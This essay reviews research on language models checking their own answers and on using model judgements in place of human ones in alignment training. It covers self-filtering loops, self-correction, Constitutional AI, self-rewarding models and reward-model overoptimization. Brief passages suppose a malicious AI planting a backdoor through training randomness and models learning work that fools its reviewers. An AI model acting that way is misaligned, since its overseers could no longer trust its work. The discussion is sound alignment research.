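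Zhang and colleagues then scrambled the input representation reversibly, so no information was lost. Models trained on a single task were hardly affected, but the benefit of joint training shrank, and joint training sometimes did worse than single-task training. So the benefit depends on more than having extra data. However, Zhang and colleagues measured generation by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and doesn't directly test whether each picture fits its prompt.

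They also made some features rare in the question-answering data but kept them in the drawing data. Models trained on both tasks recognised those features much better than models trained only on question answering. Wu and colleagues likewise found that training a model to draw geometric diagrams improved its answers to geometry problems. In both cases the tasks drew on the same knowledge, and the data for one supplied examples that the data for the other lacked.

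## Can a model improve by checking its own answers?

If a model judges answers better than it writes them, developers could improve its answers by having it write many and training it on the ones it judges right. Nobody would need to supply the right answers. Most experiments on this idea use maths problems, puzzles and factual questions, because researchers can then count how many answers are right. The only part of alignment with human intentions that these experiments measure is correctness.

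### Sample, verify, filter, train

The loop has four steps.

1. The model writes many different answers to each question.
2. The same model scores each answer, usually by prompted judgement.
3. Developers discard the answers that score below a cut-off, or give higher-scoring answers more weight.
4. They train the model on what is left, and can then start again.

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and when checking them the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% (36/54) of the accepted answers are right. If training reproduces that mixture exactly, accuracy rises from 40% to 67%.

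The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the odds of a right answer rise from 2:3 to 2:1 because the model accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, the odds don't change, whether that rate is 95% or 5%. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes the model worse.

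Because only the ratio matters, a less accurate judge can be more useful. The judge above gets 78 of 100 verdicts right. A stricter one that accepts 30% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones gets only about 71 verdicts right, because it rejects 28 correct answers, but 95% of the answers it accepts are correct. A stricter judge requires more samples, but generating them often takes little compute.

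As with calibration, it isn't enough for the judge to tell easy questions from hard ones. If it accepts every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one, the accepted answers are right more often than the model's answers overall. But the answers to easy questions are no better than before, and the training data contain no answers to hard questions.

### How both claims can hold

The loop seems to conflict with the link that Qu and colleagues proposed. It needs discrimination to exceed generation within one model, in the sense that the answers a model accepts are better than the answers it writes. The proposed link has the two abilities rising together across models. Three invented models show that both can be true:

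| Model | Right answers written | Accepts, right / wrong | Right among accepted | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 60% / 50% | 23% | 3 | 4% |
| Medium | 40% | 90% / 30% | 67% | 27 | 44% |
| Large | 70% | 95% / 15% | 94% | 24 | 79% |

The models that write better also judge better, and every model gains from filtering. But if each model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering would leave their accuracy unchanged at 20%, 40% and 70%, even though the two abilities would still rise together perfectly. The correlation depends only on how the models rank against each other, so it can't show whether each model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which the loop requires.

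### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference in real models. For a generator M and a verifier V, they define the generation-verification gap as

gap(M, V) = accuracy of M's answers after weighting by V's scores − accuracy of M's answers

The weighting is separate for each question, so a verifier that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has a gap of zero. The relative gap divides each question's gain by the largest gain possible on that question, then averages over questions.

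In the paper's example, someone earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Three of the five sampled answers correctly give $10. The verifier accepts two of those three, plus a wrong answer that adds an imaginary $2 bonus. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 points and the relative gap is 17%.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. They tried several kinds of prompted judgement. In one, the score was the probability of the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In others, the model reasoned first and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. There was also a knockout tournament, in which the model compared answers in pairs. These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, the set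 of school maths problems:

| Parameters | Answers right | Gap, score after reasoning | Relative gap, score after reasoning | Gap, probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −2.0 |
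| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 4.8 |

When the models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used in pretraining. Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic, although the 7-billion-parameter model has a slightly smaller relative gap here than the 4-billion one. The absolute gap is small and shows no clear trend. Even the largest model gained only 2.5 points, about as much as LLaMA 70B models gained on this task in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* when they chose among their own answers.

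How a model judges its answers matters as much as its size. Filtering answers by the probability the model assigned to "Correct" gave the 7-billion-parameter model its largest gain but made the 14-billion-parameter model's answers worse. The trend also disappeared in some post-trained models, including Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves. Their results for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model support this. They also cite Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but most of the gaps they list for those two models are positive. Those gaps are below one point when the model reasons first.

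### Better judges and subtler mistakes

Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models judge one another's GSM8K answers to find out why the absolute gap doesn't grow. The table shows the gain in percentage points when the judge reasons before scoring.

| Answers written by | Right before filtering | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
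| 1.5B | 48.8% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | 76.4% | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | 81.7% | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger judges helped every writer more, but better writers gained less from the same large judge. When a model judges its own answers, these two effects largely cancel.

Part of the reason is that better writers have less room to improve. But the 72B judge also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain when judging its own answers (about 12%) than when judging the smallest writer's (29%). Song and colleagues attribute this to a stronger writer's errors being harder to detect. Those errors may also fall more often on questions that the writer never answers correctly, where filtering its answers can't help.

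### Tasks where checking adds little

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the models answered between 6% and 46% correctly, but no gap reached one point, and filtering often lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds nothing here because producing a fact and recognising it both depend on whether the model learned it. However, they tested only one kind of check, the probability the model assigns to "Correct".

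In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated the facts in varied wording and contained no questions. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

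A model can also be better at generating answers than at checking them. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answers in the training text with new ones, the models wrote the new answers and stopped writing the old ones. But they still accepted both the old and new answers as correct, and nothing in the text had contradicted the old ones.

The same paper reports a large gap in GPT 5.4, tested on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the filtering formula gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87% right after filtering, up from 50%. This assumes that GPT 5.4 rejects its own wrong scores as often as it rejects the altered scores that the researchers supplied. A model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible, so the real gain is probably smaller.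 Davidson and colleagues didn't test the loop, so their results don't contradict Song and colleagues' result on Natural Questions, where the models had to judge their own mistakes.

Self-checking ought to help with Sudoku, because checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one. But when Song and colleagues tested models on 288 4-by-4 puzzles, it helped only some of the largest. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 1.7% to 7.2%, while Llama 3 70B got slightly worse and models below about 70 billion parameters gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed to check a grid, since most models had probably seen worked checks of maths during pretraining, but not of Sudoku. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the gap between checking and generating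 as far from universal, and cites work that links the success of checking to the problem's difficulty and the abilities of both generator and verifier.

### Several rounds

If the acceptance rates stayed at 90% and 30%, the invented model's accuracy would rise from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. But if the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round it writes only answers it accepts, including the wrong ones. A second round removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 67%.

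Real models behave more like the second case. Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every model size. On MATH, a harder problem set, this took about four rounds. When the score was the probability of "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model's gap almost disappeared after one round.

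Part of the improvement in the first round came from learning to put answers in the required format, not from checking. This made the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models more accurate after training than the filtered answers they had trained on. Comparing accuracy before and after training can therefore exaggerate how much a model gained from checking its own answers.

The loop also made the answers less varied. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but a large batch was less likely to contain any right answer. This can happen when a model prefers a common mistake. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question 5% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Twenty samples then have a 64% chance of including a right answer. If the model accepts 60% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, three rounds reduce that chance to 27%. Song and colleagues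 found no such loss when they filtered with the true answers, but they did find it when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, so a stronger but imperfect judge doesn't prevent the loss.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't create information that the model lacks, but it can still help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this is because a model may already rate the best answer highest but need a lot of computation to find it.

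For example, suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "B" and always finishes the same way. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "A" and produces an answer with a probability of 20%, missing the "B" answer, which has a probability of 40%. Five samples include the "B" answer 92% of the time, and comparing the likelihoods of the complete answers then identifies it as the most likely. Finding the most likely answer is intractable in the worst case, but computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy.

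Huang, Block and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts probability towards the answers the model itself scores highest. Their mathematical results use the likelihood readout as the score. They show that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens is then more likely than all the alternatives combined.

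The cost depends on how rarely the model writes its highest-scoring answer y*. The measure is the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1/π(y* | c)

where π(y* | c) is the probability of that answer given the prompt c. If the probability is always 0.4, C is 2.5, and if it is always one in a million, C is a million. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to C for any method that only samples answers and looks up their likelihoods. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid this cost, but only if the set of possible models has extra structure.

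They also tested the idea on six tasks with seven models. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, and training on answers chosen this way helped too. On MATH, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct answers had noticeably higher likelihoods than its wrong ones.

Where likelihood and correctness disagree, as in Gemma's answers about the Volvo B58, sharpening by likelihood pushes the wrong answer towards certainty.

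### Combining weak judges

A second judge can remove some of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the judges' mistakes are independent, both accept about 32 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted answers are right, up from 67% with one judge. The second judge adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

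Combining verdicts from different prompts can help, even when the prompts all go to one model. Song and colleagues found that, for Qwen-1.5 7B, verdicts from different methods of judging correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed every method improved results in nearly all cases.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, went further and combined many different models. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are right, each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and mistakes are independent. If verifier i is right with probability p_i, define x_i = 2p_i − 1. Then

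2 × (agreement rate of verifiers i and j) − 1 = x_i·x_j

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time. If pᵢ is verifier i's accuracy and xᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, then x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.16 and x₂x₃ = 0.12. So x₁² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, and the first verifier is right 90% of the time. The others are right 80% and 60% of the time. The equations also allow accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, so we must assume that the verifiers are better than chance. Weighting each vote by log(p/(1 − p)) gives 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so the first verifier outweighs the other two together.

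Weaver uses similar equations for less tidy cases, discards poor verifiers, and needs labels for only about 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers and verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, it averaged 87.7% across several maths and reasoning tasks. The paper gives the average for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another. For 70-billion-parameter models, Weaver scored an average of 14.5 points higher than taking the model's first answer.

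Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" differently from Song and colleagues. Saad-Falcon's gap is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share for which the verifier selects a right one. A large gap therefore means that the verifier often fails to select a right answer when there is one, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it is something a model can use to improve. Weaver's gains don't show that a model can improve by checking itself, because other models do most of the judging.

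### Revising an answer

Filtering only selects among existing answers. In self-correction, the model reviews an answer and writes a new one, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction, but the researchers had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests with and without using the true answers this way.

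| Model and task | First answer | Revised only while wrong | Revised twice without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the model is told which answers are wrong and revises only those, it can't lose any right ones, and on multiple-choice questions even random guesses would raise the score. Without being told, accuracy fell in all four cases. Llama-2 70B fell furthest on school maths, from 62.0% to 36.5%. Rewording the request to review the answer didn't produce an overall gain.

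The arithmetic is harsher for strong models. If a share a of first answers is right, revision breaks even only when

(share of wrong answers fixed) / (share of right answers spoiled) = a / (1 − a)

To keep its accuracy from falling when it revises its answers, a model that is right 75% of the time must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, it must fix them at 19 times the rate.

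Other apparent gains came from unfair comparisons. In one published test, the instructions for revising were more informative than the original prompt. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also examined debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate with nine responses scored 83.0% on school maths, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

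### Checks made while answering

The models in those tests answered first, then reviewed their answers when prompted. Current reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and often check their work along the way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found an average of 6.1 checks of the whole solution per trace and 19.1 local checks, in which the model examines a recent step and may correct it. Corrected steps were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced, and much more likely to lead to a correct final answer. Earlier studies of whole-solution checks found that most simply restate the answer, right or wrong. A single step is shorter to check than a full solution, and correcting it early can keep later steps from depending on the error. But we can't tell from the traces alone how often a model would have reached the right answer without the check.

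*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites evidence that many checks are "fake verification" that has little effect on the final answer. The paper also reports experiments in which Qwen2.5 models learned either to solve maths problems or only to judge their own solutions. The table shows average accuracy and length over six sets of problems, and how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

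| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy, tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy, tokens | Correct verdicts: untrained / trained to solve / trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 | 21.7%, 1,227 | 45.6% / 46.0% / 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5%, 3,273 | 29.5%, 1,936 | 59.8% / 55.2% / 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9%, 4,458 | 38.4%, 1,152 | 64.5% / 68.8% / 69.5% |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems with much shorter traces, perhaps because they made fewer pointless checks. The paper's other claim, that learning to solve doesn't improve judgement, is less well supported. It holds for the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. While the models were learning to judge, a program marked every verdict against the known answer, so the training was not a closed loop.

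Deciding whether an answer is wrong may be harder for a model than finding the mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models reason in separate steps, identify the faulty one and continue from the last correct step. This beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20–40%, but it used a perfect verifier to determine whether an answer was wrong. The same help had made self-correction look successful in 2023.

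Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models barely changed how often they produced or verified facts correctly. It made the GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

Without outside checks on its answers, a model's progress still seems to depend on its ability and the difficulty of the task. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested closed loops on puzzles where the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. A model with 4 billion parameters improved on puzzles with two or three people but couldn't produce useful training signals for puzzles with six to eight. The number of possible solutions grows from 8 with three people to 256 with eight, so a weak model will seldom produce a correct answer for its judge to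 select. A model with 1 billion parameters often made correct solutions wrong when revising them. Models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with true answers, though the paper also cites reports of successful loops with models as small as 1.5 billion.

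## Can a model's own judgement replace human judgement in alignment training?

Researchers can check a model's verdicts on maths problems against an answer key. Alignment in the broad sense, with human intentions, also involves judgements that have no key, such as whether a reply to a grieving user is kind or a refusal is too preachy. The usual standard for these is which answer people prefer. Collecting people's preferences is slow and expensive, and the preferences become unreliable when the work is too difficult for the people judging it, so developers would like models to do some of the judging.

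### Verdicts from a list of principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without human labels of which answers were harmful. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless, and wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One principle is to prefer the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training had five steps.

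1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. A pretrained model learns from the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The newly trained model writes two answers to each of about 183,000 provoking prompts. A feedback model reads both, labelled A and B, along with a principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label.
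5. A preference model learns from these labels and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its scores are the reward in reinforcement learning.

The labels are judgements obtained by prompting a model, but the model being trained usually wasn't judging itself, because the feedback model was typically a separate pretrained one. Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than reducing each judgement to a single choice. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict them to between 40% and 60% to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses.

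Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and only slightly less helpful. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair to human labels, because Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer answers that explained their objections over answers that dodged the question. The human labels came from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the less harmful answer, which rewarded dodging. Some of the new model's advantage may therefore come from a better instruction rather than better judging. That still favours the method, since rewriting a principle takes much less time than collecting new labels.

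People still wrote the principles, supplied the helpfulness labels and evaluated the results. Too much training made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

### When the model supplies its own reward

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate judge. They trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to score a reply. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the model learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation. The improved model then produced the pairs for the next round.

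| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-reward | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model improved as both a writer and a judge, but most of its skill as a judge came from people. Without the scoring examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues had kept only examples whose scores matched human rankings. Adding these examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-reward raised it by another 3. The test was built from 541 examples, so some of the 3-point gain could be chance.

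The gain in writing is larger but harder to interpret. The answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judged them, may favour longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the later models more often. That supports GPT-4's judgements, though length can sway people too. Between the first and last models, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and they did not run safety tests.

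Training on pairs helped in their experiments, but training only on the best answers, as in the filtering loop for maths, didn't. The scoring prompt also mattered a great deal. Their prompt awards a point for each criterion an answer meets. When they replaced it with one that offered a choice of quality levels, the model without scoring examples agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs, far below chance, presumably because it gave many pairs equal scores.

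Researchers have since modified the loop without showing that it can run unaided. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions do poorly in maths and has the model judge individual steps of a solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the different rewards that can be read from one model agree. Its experiments used examples of judgements from another model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, and kept only those that gave the preferred answer the higher score. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports a judge that gave useful rewards for training other models. But it leaves unfinished its work on self-reward and on how the quality of a model's answer to a problem relates to the quality of its verdicts on that problem.

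A recent theory of why the loop works uses a different kind of verdict. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. Each round trains the new model π′ so that, for any two answers y and z to the same prompt,

log [π′(y)/π(y)] − log [π′(z)/π(z)] = log π(y) − log π(z)

Rearranging gives π′(y)/π′(z) = [π(y)/π(z)]², so each round squares the odds between any two answers. If one answer starts with a probability of 60% and the only other answer with 40%, the first rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is better. This sharpening by likelihood doesn't explain why scoring answers against written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, should improve the answers.

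### Is evaluating work easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defended a broader version of this approach in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to do most of the alignment research and people to evaluate it with help from AI. This plan requires evaluation to be easier than generation, which he considers a very general principle. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build.

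Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. He calls this incredibly high and compares it with the 70% to 80% agreement among people who label answers for OpenAI.

The 77% agreement is less impressive after adjusting for chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. With that baseline, the formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used gives an adjusted agreement of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Labellers who choose between two answers and agree 75% of the time score 0.50. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are right, any more than a model's agreement with itself does. The example still shows that 12 hours of review produce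 some information about 1,000 hours of work.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking is easier than solving. The problems that computer scientists have in mind belong to a class called NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. So the argument shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

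Defenders of the principle answer that an evaluator needn't accept every program. If it isn't clear whether a program stops, the evaluator can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. The evaluator can also get help from an AI system. It may be very hard to find a security hole in a large program, but once the system has pointed one out, a person can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack.

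But confirming and repairing a series of flaws doesn't establish that none remains. Nobody reports hidden flaws, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Researchers could make progress by planting flaws and measuring how long reviewers take to confirm them once a critic has explained them. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, the tricks seem fairly easy to recognise after someone points them out. This supports the defenders, at least for tricks that people invent.

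The two sides also sometimes discuss different claims. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a belief that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make almost any kind of work viable to delegate. But checking a solution can be easier than producing it and still be hard. A buyer who can't find a refrigerator's hidden defects probably couldn't build a better one either. Knowing that evaluation is easier than generation may be enough for deciding whether to delegate, but training requires correct verdicts, because a model also learns from wrong ones.

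The difficulty of evaluating work depends on what the evaluator must find out. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, points out that engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check whether the site works. Checking that the code contains no security holes is harder. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some kinds of alignment research are also easier to evaluate than others.

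Leike accepts several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and an adversary can deliberately make work hard to judge. For instance, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Rewriting code may also be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it if people can't safely run it.

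This exception could cover much of what matters in training, even if the system isn't malicious. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay that sets out Leike's plan, objects that selecting for research that looks promising to reviewers also selects for research that fools them. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Football supporters don't face it because the players are trying to win matches, not to look as if they are winning.

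### Do judgements of value carry over to new situations?

A judge may also have to evaluate situations unlike any it saw in training. Some alignment researchers fear that a model's capabilities will carry over to such situations better than its good behaviour will. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His essay was prompted by the conjecture, in a paper on training with human feedback, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains.

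Millidge gives five reasons. Reward models are often small additions to a language model and need little training. A judge that is unsure can assume an outcome is bad, but an agent must still decide what to do. Results in complexity theory suggest that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People judge outcomes far more easily than they bring them about. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. He adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a model can learn them from ordinary text.

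These reasons are not equally strong. A reward model may be a single extra layer, but that layer takes the internal activations of the whole language model as input, so it depends on that model's abilities more than its size suggests. Caution when unsure is a good policy only if the judge's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. In Fetaya and colleagues' example of the ball and shell, a classifier with a tiny average error was confidently wrong about the items that an adversary would choose. The comparison with people is more persuasive for familiar outcomes than for new institutions or technologies, because experts often disagree about whether those would turn out well.

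A model may also judge well without acting on its judgement. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that neural networks' preference for simple solutions helps competent behaviour generalise more than it helps aligned behaviour. On this view, the main danger isn't that a model will misunderstand what its supervisors want. Millidge could be right that models will understand human values but wrong that they will pursue them. He grants that researchers don't fully understand how to instil values in a model. His argument therefore supports using a model as a judge more than it supports trusting the same model as an agent.

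### Wrong rankings and familiar answers

A model's probabilities often rank answers differently from people, even after preference training, which is supposed to teach the model which answers people like. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often a model gave a higher likelihood to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected. Most of the leading preference-tuned models did so for less than 60% of pairs on common datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

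The reward implied by direct preference optimisation depends on how much tuning changes an answer's probability, which helps to explain the result. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and tuning changes these to 0.02 and 0.05. The preferred answer's probability has doubled and the other has halved, so the implied reward ranks the pair correctly. The loss for that pair falls, although the model is still two and a half times as likely to write the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training is poor at reversing even mild ranking errors in the original model. The implied reward can rank the same pairs better, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found that it relies more on superficial features of the wording than an ordinary reward model does, and generalises worse when the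 wording changes.

Prompted judgement has a different bias, towards the model's own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models compare summaries of news articles. The models gave their own summaries higher scores than people's ratings justified. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries nearly three quarters of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the bias grew roughly in proportion, which suggests that recognition contributes to it.

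A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, though, and ratings of summaries are too subjective to show whether they are. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. The models that answered better also judged better, and much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when models answered wrongly, the stronger ones showed a more pronounced preference for their own answers. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this preference for wrong answers.

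In the self-rewarding loop, one model writes all the candidates, so a general preference for its own writing can't favour one over another. A preference for familiar wording still can, because some answers are more typical of the model than others. This bias does the most damage where the model is confidently wrong, because its own judgement then reinforces the mistake.

### Optimising against a learned judge

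The stock phrases in Constitutional AI came from training too hard for a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people evaluate every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the large model's score, which stood for true quality.

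At first both scores rose. After a while the proxy's score kept rising and the true score fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the original one. When the researchers optimised by writing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest, a simple formula fitted the change in the true score:

R = d·(α − β·d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. R is highest at d = α/(2β) and negative beyond α/β. For this method the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. If we use that bound and the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gains about 0.90, and the best of 100 gains 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.02 by a million. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels,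 reached higher peaks.

These experiments used an artificial standard of quality, which makes the measurement clean but leaves out real people's inconsistency. It may also be easier for a proxy to learn from another neural network than to learn what people want. So the general shape of the curve is more informative than the position of its peak.

Some evidence supports Millidge's suggestion that an unsure judge should assume the worst. In a similar artificial setting, Coste and colleagues (2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*) trained several proxies and, in one version, used only the lowest score for each answer. This kind of cautious scoring practically eliminated the decline when they chose the best of many answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Like Weaver's combined verifiers, it can't remove a mistake that all the proxies share.

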